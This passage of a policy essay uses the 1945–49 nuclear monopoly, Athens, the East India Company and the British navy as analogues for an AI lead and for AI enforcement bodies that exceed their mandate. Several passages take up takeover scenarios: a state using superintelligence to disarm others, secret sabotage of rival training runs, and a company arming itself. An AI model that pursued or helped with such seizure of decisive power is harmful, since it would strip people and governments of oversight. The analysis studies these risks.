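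None of this shows how often narrow powers grow, and famous cases are a poor guide. Suppose there are 100 enforcement powers, and ten of them spread. Spreading causes scandals and lawsuits, so historians write about nine of those ten. Powers that stay narrow, such as fisheries inspection, attract less attention, so historians write about only nine of the other 90. A reader of these histories would conclude that half of all such powers spread, when the true figure is a tenth.

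The cases here have the same defect, even though they include narrow ones, because somebody had to think each one worth remembering. Secrecy causes an error in the other direction. The Treasury's use of SWIFT data stayed secret for almost five years, and other programmes may never have been found. Even a low annual chance that a power will spread adds up over the decades an AI enforcer might need to last. If the chance is 2% in any year, it is 18% over ten years and 64% over fifty.

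### Warning signs in an AI enforcement body

One way to tell whether an AI enforcement body is exceeding its purpose is to ask whether its orders would still make sense if the AI in question were harmless. An order to close a lab because its model can design a pathogen would not, so it fits the body's purpose. An order to close a lab because its owner won't cooperate, or because its model gives answers that officials dislike, would make just as much sense, which suggests overreach. This test is better than counting inspections, because even an honest body would have to inspect more places as dangerous training needs fewer chips.

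Another sign is a shift from published rules to private instructions. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* criticizes American AI policy for having no thresholds for deciding when a company has broken its commitments, no named agency to judge, and no requirement that officials publish their reasons. Cato is a libertarian think tank and would object to most regulation, but outsiders can check these points. If a body's orders increasingly come as letters to single companies, nobody can compare how it treats its friends and its critics. Lists of "trusted partners" deserve the same attention. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving its own party early access to the best model before an election and denying it to the other party.

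Outsiders could also count how often police, tax and immigration agencies ask for the body's data, and how often they get it. The first request will probably concern a dreadful crime such as a kidnapping, and refusing it will look heartless. Outsiders could check whether the body grants it under an existing rule or makes an exception. Other warning signs are emergency powers that officials renew each year without new evidence, and a budget that keeps rising while the number of dangerous projects falls.

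Purchases and technical standards may give the earliest warning, because a body usually acquires an ability before it claims the authority to use it. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, observes that the executive order of June 2026, despite its disclaimer, called for a government benchmark to measure when a model has become dangerous, which a licensing system would need. The Center welcomes this, and a benchmark has good uses even without licensing. A body whose job is to count chips would find it harder to explain buying face-recognition software, and a legislature that saw the contract could ask about it before anyone used the software.

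## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. This is the closest any country has come to being the sole holder of a decisive weapon. Americans argued over whether to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up, use the bomb as a threat, or put atomic energy under international control. Their government tried the last two without much conviction, and neither stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

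### How large the advantage was

For most of its four-year nuclear monopoly, the United States had very few bombs. The official count is in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives a higher count.

| Year | Bombs, official count | Total explosive power, in kilotons | Bombs, Gartner's count |
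|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9,530 | 369 |

By the official figures, the whole stockpile of 1948 was about as powerful as one average American weapon of 1955. Even the lower count of bombs probably overstates how many were ready to use. In April 1947 the United States had parts for perhaps seven bombs but no complete ones. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), 39 men needed more than two days to assemble a bomb, and through 1948 only about 30 bombers, all based in New Mexico, could carry one. The bombers would have had to fly from overseas bases to reach most Soviet targets.

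Hardly anyone in the government knew how small the arsenal was. In September 1945 the air force asked for at least 123 bombs and preferably 466. A war plan of January 1946 assumed that 196 were available, but the real number was about seven, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). President Harry Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the true figure in 1947.

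In May 1949, three months before the Soviet test, a committee of six officers reported on what the opening atomic attack in the current war plan, TROJAN, would achieve (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*). The attack would hit 70 urban areas in about 30 days. Rosenberg puts the number of bombs in the plan at 133, more than the United States had when the Joint Chiefs of Staff adopted it in December 1948. The committee assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because a separate study was examining whether they would.

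On that generous assumption, the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million, out of 28 million in the target cities. It would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, though not permanently. The committee did not expect surrender and thought the bombing would confirm Soviet propaganda for most Soviet citizens and make them more willing to fight. This was plausible, since the Soviet Union had just won a war with Germany despite losing about 27 million people. Soviet armies could still advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East, though they would later run short of fuel. The officers nevertheless wanted to use the bomb early in any war, since nothing else could do so much damage so fast.

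The nuclear monopoly did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. The United States could have devastated Soviet cities, but it could not have protected its allies from the Soviet army, and it lost its monopoly after four years. It might have done better if it had put bombs ahead of everything else from 1945. It could probably then have had many more by 1948, since the official stockpile grew thirteenfold between 1947 and 1949 even without that priority.

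Stopping the Soviet bomb project would have been a smaller task than winning a war. A few bombs on the right reactors and factories might have delayed it for years. The main obstacle was that the United States knew too little about the project to find those targets.

### The argument for preventive war

Zaidi and Dafoe list the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among those who favoured force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country got far. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum threatening to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted international control. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly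 said that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

Bertrand Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war, although the British philosopher had gone to prison during the First World War for his pacifist writing and later led campaigns against nuclear weapons. In October 1945 he wrote that a group of nations should form a confederation with a monopoly of atomic force and invite the Soviet Union to join. If it still refused after time to reflect, he wrote, war would be justified, and a pretext "would not be difficult to find". In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that a strong enough alliance could say to Russia, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". Hayhurst (1991) counts at least twelve occasions between 1945 and 1949 on which Russell proposed pressing the Soviet Union into accepting international control.

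The belief that Bertrand Russell wanted an immediate attack comes mostly from a talk he gave at Westminster School in London in November 1948. Nigel Lawson, a pupil there who later became Britain's finance minister, remembered him concluding that America had to launch a nuclear attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb. The printed version is less definite. In it, Russell gave three alternatives "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in": war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, a far worse war afterwards, or submission. He dismissed submission and clearly preferred the early war to the late one, but earlier in the talk he had hoped that Western strength would persuade the Russians not to fight.

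Blitz concludes in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that Russell advocated a conditional threat meant to prevent war. Perkins mostly agrees in *Russell and Preventive War*, but points out that Russell wanted the West to carry out the threat if the Soviet Union refused. It therefore matters whether he expected a refusal. When he made the proposal in public, he usually thought there was a reasonable chance that the Soviet Union would give in. In a private letter of May 1948, however, he wrote, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."

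Perkins seems right that this is much the same as recommending war, since a person who urges an ultimatum and expects the other side to reject it has accepted the war that would follow. Russell denied for years that he had advocated preventive war. When the BBC asked him in 1959, he said it was "entirely true" that he had and that he did not repent, according to The Spectator (1996).

In 1947, the American diplomat George Kennan had already given a good argument against ultimatums. He thought Soviet leaders could be flexible, but that a public threat might make it too damaging for them to yield even if they wanted to.

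### Using the bomb as leverage

American officials hoped at first that the bomb's mere existence would make Moscow more accommodating, without an ultimatum. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, took this view in 1945 but dropped it within months, when he saw that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought the United States might trade atomic information for more liberal government inside the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe consider this idea a complete misunderstanding of what Soviet leaders wanted.

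In June 1948 Stalin closed the land routes into West Berlin, although only the United States had atomic bombs. The Western powers supplied the city by air until he reopened the routes the following May. The monopoly may have helped deter Soviet forces from shooting down the supply planes, but the Soviets had plenty of other reasons to avoid a war. It is hard to name a concession that the United States clearly won because of the bomb.

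### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

International control was the official policy. In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which gave the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, and their physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) rejected the simplest scheme, in which countries promise not to build bombs and inspectors check on them. The consultants thought inspectors could not keep up with rival national industries that were always close to being able to make weapons.

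The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries could do research and generate electricity under licence. The Authority would also do its own weapons research, so that its staff would know at least as much as anyone trying to cheat. Inspectors would not have to determine whether a government intended a dangerous plant for electricity or for bombs, because any such plant not run by the Authority would be illegal. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no country would have all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

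The plan relied heavily on denaturing, which meant mixing reactor fuel with another isotope to make it useless for weapons. The consultants admitted that a capable country could reverse this. Other scientists, and Groves, criticised them for depending on it, and it has never worked as they hoped.

### The Baruch Plan

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch revised it to leave more of the mining and refining to private companies and to add penalties. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) called for swift and certain punishment of any country that had a bomb or the material for one, seized the Authority's plants, obstructed its work, or ran dangerous projects without a licence. No member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. Baruch argued that there would be no time for long debates,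 because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months.

Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann thought Baruch's stand on the veto was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war with it, and the United Nations' voting rules would hardly matter. They seem to have been right, which means that Baruch spent much of his effort on the clause that was hardest for Moscow to accept and did the least for anyone's safety.

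The order in which each side would give things up was a more serious problem. The two American documents left the details to later negotiation, but together they imply roughly this sequence.

| Stage | What the Soviet Union would give up | What the United States would give up |
|---|---|---|
| While countries negotiated | Nothing | Enough information to show that the plan could work |
| When the Authority started work | Secrecy about its uranium, and the right to keep surveyors out | The same, and most of its remaining scientific secrets |
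| When the Authority took over production | Its mines and plants, and its hope of building a bomb | Its mines and plants, and its manufacturing methods |
| When the whole system worked | Nothing more | Its bombs, and the knowledge of how to build them |

The plan carried some risk for the United States, since Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten another country's five-year bomb program by up to a year. But the committee set no date for the United States to stop making bombs, and in Baruch's version production would end only when an adequate system was in operation. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, since Washington could learn where the Soviet uranium was, then abandon the plan and keep its arsenal. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same complaint in 1946, saying that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American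 ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and would have to show both first under the plan.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with disarmament first. Countries would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty's taking effect. Each government would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. The United States was unlikely to agree, because it would have had to disarm before it knew what anyone else was hiding.

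Moscow had reasons to refuse the Baruch Plan whatever the order of its stages. Foreign inspectors could have located Soviet atomic plants for American bombers, and their freedom to travel would have threatened a government that depended on secrecy. The United States and its friends had a majority in the United Nations, so they would probably have dominated the Authority too.

Stalin also wanted a bomb, and in August 1945 he had launched a crash programme to build one. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes telegrams from his files in which he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, added permanent international inspection to their own proposal in November 1946. They added it after the Americans attacked them for leaving it out, and the change doesn't show that they thought agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain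 that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and had understood that Truman would not give up his.

The Commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A Soviet veto in the Security Council would have stopped them from taking effect, and by then the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed for several reasons, any one of which might have been enough. The episode is weak evidence that the holder of a decisive weapon will give it up, because the United States offered to do so on terms it did not expect the Soviet Union to accept, and never had to carry out the offer.

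### Why the United States did not attack

The shortage of bombs explains at most part of why the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union. Planners believed they had 196 bombs when they had seven, so the shortage can't explain their restraint. Truman may have been more cautious after he learned the real figure in 1947, but the shortage soon ended. By 1952 the United States had 841 bombs and the Soviet Union had perhaps 50, with no good way to deliver them to American cities, yet the United States still didn't attack.

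The Soviet army is a better explanation, because it was there throughout. American forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million by 1947. OSTI's *International Control*, an official history, gives the threat from Soviet troops in Europe as a reason why Washington would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls. Those troops also made using the bomb unattractive, since the Harmon committee expected them to overrun much of Western Europe even if an atomic attack went perfectly. A war would also have been very hard to finish, because somebody would have had to invade and occupy the largest country in the world, or else return every few years to bomb whatever it had rebuilt.

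American voters wanted their soldiers home and did not want a preventive war. Zaidi and Dafoe find that public support for one grew appreciably only after 1950, when there was a Soviet bomb to fear. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use a monopoly while it lasts, because the danger that might persuade people to act was hard to see until it was too late to prevent.

There is some direct evidence of moral aversion. On August 10, 1945, Truman ordered a halt to further atomic bombing, and according to Wallace's diary he told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. NSC-68, the government's main strategy paper of 1950, rejected preventive war partly because a surprise attack would be "repugnant" to many Americans. But Truman had let the military destroy two cities that week, and NSC-68 also cited allied opinion and the difficulty of building a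 stable order afterwards. Since the moral and practical objections led to the same decision, we can't tell from the record whether the moral ones would have been enough by themselves.

Many officials also thought they had plenty of time, although the government's senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which turned out to be about right. In 1948 Groves was still comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, and some policymakers were so confident that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. This confidence explains why there was so little urgency before August 1949, but not why the United States held back afterwards.

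The Soviet army and the burden of a war together seem to account for most of the American restraint. A monopoly holder that faced neither might behave quite differently.

### The two bombs that fell

The United States had a nuclear monopoly when it dropped the only atomic bombs ever used in war, so no other country could reply in kind. The economist Kaushik Basu makes this point in a 2026 column about AI in Mint, an Indian newspaper, and argues that restraint took hold only after the Soviet Union and others had bombs too. He suggests that the same logic may apply to AI, and that the United States need not rush ahead for fear of China.

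The fact is correct, but it concerns one decision made near the end of a world war. The United States kept its monopoly for another four years after Nagasaki and used no more atomic bombs in war. It later fought enemies without atomic weapons in Korea and Vietnam and didn't use its own there either, although those enemies had powerful allies. So a monopoly doesn't guarantee use, and things other than fear of direct retaliation can also prevent it. Basu's argument still counts against the assumption that a weapon is safest in one country's hands, because Japan's inability to retaliate must have made the decision in 1945 easier.

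### Where an AI lead would differ

An AI lead would leave much less time for debate than the nuclear monopoly did. Baruch gave his speech ten months after Hiroshima, and the Commission voted six months later. The current American lead over Chinese labs would have run out before that vote. In 1948, American officials put off deciding whether to use their advantage. Officials who expected to lose theirs within a year would find that harder.

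A government might also be able to sabotage a rival's AI training run in secret and deny it, whereas nobody could have secretly bombed Soviet reactors. Voters and allies helped to restrain Truman, but they could not object to sabotage they never heard about.

The atomic bomb was a poor tool for coercion because it could do little except kill enormous numbers of people. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on decisive advantages, describes a hypothetical state that could disarm every other country without killing anyone or damaging anything. Such a state could disable the opposing army along with the weapons, so it would avoid both of the main obstacles that the United States faced in the 1940s. This is probably the most important difference from the nuclear monopoly, though it depends on a capability that nobody has yet.

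It might be easier or harder to keep comparable AI from a second actor than it was to keep the bomb from a second country. The United States could not find the Soviet bomb project or keep its own secrets. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed information to Moscow, and the American government published a technical account of its own project, which the Soviet secret police had translated and printed in 30,000 copies. Large data centres are easier to find than a hidden laboratory, and the leader's AI could help locate them. But private companies in many countries develop AI, much of the research is public, and a thief can copy a finished model far more easily than a uranium plant.

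A second holder might also matter less with AI than with nuclear weapons. Once a country can be sure of striking back with nuclear weapons, more of them add little to its safety, so the Soviet Union never needed to match every American bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further advances in AI would stop being worthwhile. A country that built its first superintelligence a year after the leader might therefore still be at the leader's mercy.

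## Athens, the East India Company and the British navy

Athens and the British East India Company turned a military advantage into rule over others, which the United States never did with its nuclear monopoly. Athens had begun by defending its allies, and the Company by trading with Asia. The British navy also moved far from its original purpose when it used its command of the sea to suppress other countries' slave trade, but this never led to a world government.

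### Athens and its allies

In 480 and 479 BC an alliance of Greek cities defeated a Persian invasion. Cities on the coasts and islands of the Aegean Sea still needed a fleet to keep the Persians away, and Athens had by far the largest. In the winter of 478–477 BC these cities formed an alliance under Athenian leadership, which historians call the Delian League because it kept its treasury on the island of Delos. Members supplied either ships or money, known as tribute. Athens provided the commanders and the treasurers, and decided how much each city owed. The Athenian historian Thucydides puts the first total tribute at 460 talents of silver. At wages common later in the century, one talent would pay the 200 men on a warship for about a month.

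The League's members swore to have the same friends and enemies, and dropped lumps of iron into the sea to show that the oath would hold until the iron floated. When the island of Naxos tried to leave, probably around 470 BC, Athens besieged it and forced it back in. The siege still had some connection with the League's purpose, because Persia remained a danger and every departure weakened the fleet. It is hard to see such a connection in the case of Thasos, which rebelled in 465 BC over trading posts and a mine that Athens wanted. After a siege of more than two years, Thasos had to pull down its walls, hand over its warships and the mine, and pay Athens money.

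Most members had by then chosen to send money instead of ships. Thucydides blamed them for what followed, because their payments built up the Athenian navy and left them without the ships and experience they needed to rebel. By 440 BC only Samos, Chios and the cities of Lesbos still had substantial fleets.

In 454 BC, after losing a large expedition in Egypt, Athens moved the treasury from Delos to Athens, perhaps for safety. Serious fighting with Persia stopped about five years later, but the tribute continued. Some of it may have helped pay for the Parthenon, though historians disagree about how much.

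Athenian courts also gained power over the allies. After Athens put down a revolt at Chalcis, the city could still try its own officials, but cases that might end in death, exile or loss of citizen rights could go to Athens. An anonymous contemporary writer known as the Old Oligarch wrote that the courts let Athenians manage the allied cities without leaving home.

Samos rebelled in 440 BC and Mytilene, the main city of Lesbos, in 428. Mytilene's envoys told the Spartans that their city had joined the League to free the Greeks from Persia and had no wish to help Athens enslave them. Athens was by then at war with Sparta and short of money. In 425 BC it raised the League's total tribute assessment to more than 1,460 talents, over three times the original figure.

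Pericles, the leading Athenian statesman, told his fellow citizens in 430 BC that their empire was like a tyranny, which might have been wrong to take but would be dangerous to give up. Someone who had held other countries back for years with a decisive AI lead might likewise think it dangerous to give up that lead, because those countries might want revenge.

Athens lost a huge force in Sicily in 413 BC. Many allies rebelled, and Persia, the League's original enemy, paid for Spartan ships. Sparta captured most of the last Athenian fleet in 405 BC, and Athens surrendered the following year, keeping only twelve warships.

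Historians disagree about how much the allies minded being ruled. Thucydides thought most were eager to rebel. In 1954 G. E. M. de Ste. Croix argued that poorer people in the allied cities often preferred Athens to their own rich, whom Athens kept out of power. Donald Bradeen replied in 1960 that the empire was much less popular than de Ste. Croix had claimed.

Scholars also disagree about when Athens became harsh. Several of its strictest decrees are undated, and scholars long assigned them to the 440s based on the shapes of the letters. Harold Mattingly argued for the 420s, and a 1990 laser examination of one inscription supported him by showing that the old letter shapes had stayed in use longer than most scholars believed. If he was right, Athens tightened its control mainly because of the war with Sparta, and less through gradual change in peacetime.

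The allies' decision to pay for Athens's fleet is the most useful part of this history for an AI coalition. Countries that gave up their own AI projects in return for a share of the leader's project would be in a similar position. They would probably find it harder to start again than a Greek city found it to build warships. But Athens always had strong enemies outside the League, and they eventually defeated it. A holder of a decisive strategic advantage would have no such enemies, at least by definition.

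### The East India Company

Elizabeth I gave the East India Company a monopoly of English trade with Asia in 1600. The Company hired soldiers to guard its warehouses and forts. By the mid-eighteenth century the Mughal Empire, which had ruled most of India, was breaking up. The Company had ships, credit, Indian allies and well-drilled troops whom it paid regularly. In 1757 its commander Robert Clive won the Battle of Plassey, largely because a general on the other side had agreed to hold back, and the victory gave the Company great influence over Bengal. In 1765, after the Company had won another victory, the emperor granted it the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces.

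From then on, the Company could pay soldiers with Indian taxes and use the soldiers to win more land to tax. Many Indian rulers signed treaties under which they gave up an independent foreign policy and paid for Company troops on their territory, much as the Athenian allies had paid for Athenian ships. A ruler who fell behind on payments might have to hand over land instead.

In a Bloomberg column comparing AI companies with the East India Company, Gautam Mukunda writes that the East India Company minted coins, ran courts and had an army of about 260,000. He adds that it raised taxes during the Bengal famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least a million people and perhaps as many as ten million. The higher figure comes from an official's guess at the time that a third of the population had died, and many historians now think it is too high.

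Parliament took control of the Company in steps over 91 years.

| Year | What Parliament did | What the Company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1767 | Made it pay the state £400,000 a year, and limited its dividends | Its government of Bengal |
| 1773 | Lent it £1.4 million, provided for a governor-general and a supreme court in Bengal, and made the directors show ministers their political letters | Daily administration and its trade monopoly |
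| 1784 | Gave a government board control over its civil, military and tax policy | Most appointments, and trade |
| 1813 | Opened the India trade to competitors and asserted the Crown's sovereignty | The tea and China trades, and administration |
| 1833 | Ended its trading business | Administration, in trust for the Crown |
| 1853 | Opened civil service posts to competitive examination | Administration until Parliament decided otherwise |
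| 1858 | Transferred its government and army to the Crown | Little except its remaining financial affairs, until 1874 |

Most of these steps came when the Company needed something. In 1773 it was nearly bankrupt, and from 1793 its charter expired every twenty years, so Parliament could demand changes in return for renewing it. A government might get similar leverage over an AI company from permits that expire unless the government renews them, or from contracts and loans the company can't do without.

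Parliament was slow partly because many of its members profited from the Company. By Mukunda's account, nearly a quarter of the House of Commons in the 1770s owned Company shares or received money from the Company. Reformers also had to say who would get the Company's power. In 1783 the politician Charles James Fox proposed a bill that would have let commissioners named in Parliament run the Company and hand out its well-paid jobs. Opponents said this would allow Fox's party to buy control of British politics. George III let it be known that he would regard anyone who voted for the bill as his enemy, and the House of Lords rejected it.

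The law of 1784 also declared that conquest in India was "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation". Fourteen years later, a new governor-general, Richard Wellesley, began one of the Company's largest expansions there. Letters between India and London took about half a year, so London often learned of a war long after it had started. The directors complained about the expense, and Wellesley left in 1805, but Britain kept most of what he had conquered. Although messages now arrive instantly, AI may create a similar problem if a company's systems can do in a week what regulators need a year to review.

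The Indian rebellion of 1857 finally persuaded Parliament to abolish Company rule, and the British Crown then ruled India until 1947. Parliament had removed a private ruler but kept the power the Company had built. Something similar could happen if a government seized a lab that had gained a decisive lead.

In *The Company-State* (2011), the historian Philip Stern disputes the usual story of a trading firm that stumbled into government. He argues that the Company was a political body from early on, since it governed settlements, raised taxes and made war in the seventeenth century. On this view, 1765 changed the scale of its rule more than its nature. That seems right about its settlements, but ruling a few port towns did not prepare anyone in London to control a government of tens of millions of people.

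AI companies do not yet have comparable power. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay in a law journal, likens technology companies to the East India Company. It says they may lack the Company's economic and military strength, but their cultural and political influence may be greater. The AI labs are also within easy reach of their own government, whereas the Company's army was on the other side of the world from Britain. A closer parallel would be the company in Forethought's industrial route, which grows rich enough to arm itself.

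### The British navy and the slave trade

Britain defeated the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar in 1805, and for decades afterwards no other navy could match Britain's. Parliament had paid for those ships to defend Britain and its trade. In 1807 it banned British subjects from the slave trade, although British ships had carried 52% of the captives taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, according to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*. Other countries could take over the trade, so the navy began to stop their slave ships as well.

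At first, the war with Napoleon made it easy for the navy to stop slave ships. A country at war could search neutral ships for enemy goods, and British captains put that right to a good use it was not meant for, looking for slaves. Martinez, in *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law*, describes the case of the *Amedie*, an American ship that the navy captured in 1808 with 105 captives on board. British judges presumed that slave trading was illegal unless the owner could prove that his own country allowed it.

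The right to search ended with the war. In 1817, in the case of the French ship *Le Louis*, a British judge ruled that the navy could not search foreign ships in peacetime unless a treaty allowed it or the ship was a pirate. Britain therefore needed other countries' permission, which it partly bought by paying Spain £400,000, and by paying Portugal £300,000 and forgiving the rest of a loan. The Netherlands agreed more readily. Each country accepted mutual searches and mixed courts, in which one British judge and one from the other country decided whether a captured ship had been trading in slaves. If the judges disagreed, a lottery chose an arbitrator from one of the two countries to settle the case.

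These courts heard more than 600 cases and freed almost 80,000 people, but they were less balanced than they looked. At the British-Brazilian court in Sierra Leone, British judges decided 81 of the 109 cases alone, often because Brazil had left its seats empty. The judges disagreed in ten of the others, and each time the arbitrator voted with his countryman.

Slave traders found gaps in the treaties. They could change flags, and they could wait until the last moment to load captives, because many early treaties did not allow the navy to seize an empty ship. The *Maria da Gloria* had more than 400 captives on board when a British ship caught it. The court in Rio de Janeiro refused the case because the ship was Portuguese, and the court in Sierra Leone, across the Atlantic, had to release the ship because the capture took place south of the equator. The captives then crossed the ocean again.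 *International Criminal Law and Legal Memories of Abolition* argues that the courts freed people when a ship's capture was lawful, and did not treat freedom as a right the captives had as human beings.

### What the campaign cost and achieved

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mostly from disease, and that it cost an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. The 1.78% figure needs explanation because people often quote it as the cost of the naval patrols.

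| Source of loss | Share of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal work | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24% |

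The items add up to 1.95%, slightly more than the total Kaufmann and Pape give. Nearly all of it is business Britain gave up or the cost of freeing slaves in its own colonies, and only about a fortieth went to coercing other countries. The historian Alan Lester points out that campaigners for a memorial to the sailors have attributed the whole sum to the navy's West Africa squadron.

That small share still paid for a serious effort. At its peak the campaign occupied about 15% of the navy's warships and nearly 10% of its sailors, according to figures from the historian David Eltis that Lester quotes. The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), which summarises new research by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan. The number freed is roughly one in twenty of the 3.2 million people whom traders took from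 West Africa between 1808 and 1863, an estimate reported in The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships*.

The people the courts freed often had less than full freedom. By Martinez's account, the courts freed about 65,000 people in Sierra Leone, who lived much as other free Africans there did, but several thousand more in Cuba and Brazil had to work as "apprentices" and were practically slaves.

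Estimates of the campaign's effect vary widely. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade, while Eltis thought naval suppression did very little. Captures at sea stopped only a small part of the trade. The estimates differ partly because Kaufmann and Pape also count the decisions of Brazil and Cuba to stop importing slaves, which they made under British pressure.

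Historians have also argued about Britain's motives. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams claimed that Britain turned against slavery because its sugar colonies were already in decline. Most historians now reject the claim that the colonies were declining, since British sugar production was at a record high just before the ban. Gwee and Tan find that members of Parliament who voted to keep the patrols acted mainly out of conviction. Kaufmann and Pape agree that abolitionists were sincere, but think they succeeded because British parties were evenly matched and needed their votes.

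### Brazil in 1850

Brazil was the largest remaining market. Britain had made it promise to ban the slave trade in return for recognising its independence, and Brazil passed a ban in 1831, but hardly anyone enforced it. In 1845 Parliament authorised the navy to seize Brazilian slave ships and bring them before British courts. The government's own lawyers came to doubt that this was legal.

In 1849 and 1850 British warships began to operate in Brazilian waters and enter harbours, and one exchanged fire with a fort at Paranaguá. On July 8, 1850, most members of Brazil's lower house backed strong resistance to the British. Three days later the emperor and his council began to abolish the slave trade, and by 1853 it had almost disappeared.

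The conservative historian Niall Ferguson has written that Britain simply sent a gunboat. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) replies that British force had failed before, and that Brazil's government had only just become strong enough to enforce such a law. Its leaders also had their own reasons to give way, since they feared slave revolts, a ruined export trade and having Britain as an enemy in a coming conflict with Argentina. The best explanation seems to be that British force determined when Brazil acted, and that Brazilian officials made the ban work, because the British navy could not inspect every beach and plantation.

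### Why naval supremacy did not become world government

Britain could have helped set up something closer to a world authority. In 1818 Russia proposed a permanent international body against the slave trade, with a directing council, courts and, in the most ambitious version, a naval force that could search ships of every flag. According to Martinez, Britain doubted that such a new and complicated system would work. It preferred separate treaties that each gave its navy a limited right to search.

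Countries with navies of their own could refuse even that. France never joined the mixed courts, and in 1845 French public anger forced Britain to suspend an earlier search agreement. The United States held out until 1862. Britain could have seized their ships anyway, but it would have risked war with countries whose trade and goodwill it valued.

British institutions also hindered the navy's campaign against the slave trade. In 1840 a naval officer, Joseph Denman, landed at Gallinas on the West African coast and destroyed the buildings where traders held their captives. Ministers rewarded him, but their successors decided that such raids were illegal, and a slave trader sued him in an English court. Denman won only in 1848, and other captains were more cautious in the meantime. In 1850 members of Parliament who thought the patrols wasted money and lives tried to end them, but lost by 232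 votes to 154.

The campaign did sometimes lead to territorial expansion. When Portugal resisted a stricter treaty in 1839, the foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, wrote privately that a Portuguese declaration of war would be "so much the better", since several Portuguese colonies would suit Britain well. Britain didn't take them, and Portugal signed in 1842. But Britain intervened in Lagos in 1851, partly to stop the slave trade there, and annexed it ten years later.

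Most of Britain's empire had other origins, and the East India Company was conquering much of India during these decades. So the navy's restraint is hard to explain by anything unique to British morals or government.

### How the three cases compare

| | Athens | East India Company | British navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | The largest fleet in the Aegean | Disciplined troops, credit and ships | Command of the sea |
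| First justification | Defence against Persia | Trade with Asia | Defence of Britain and its trade |
| Later use | Ruling and taxing its allies | Ruling and taxing much of India | Stopping other countries' slave trade |
| Who resisted | Allies, Sparta and Persia | Indian states and rebels, and Parliament | Slave-trading states, France, the United States and some British politicians |
| How it ended | Military defeat in 404 BC | The Crown took over in 1858 | The Atlantic trade ended by about 1867, and the navy remained dominant |

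Money seems to explain much of the difference. Athens used tribute to pay for the ships that collected it, and the Company used Bengal's taxes to pay the soldiers who conquered more of India, so both had the means and a reason to expand. The British navy's patrols against the slave trade brought in almost no money. Captains earned rewards for captures, but the government had to fund the patrols through taxes, and Parliament could have stopped the campaign in any year.

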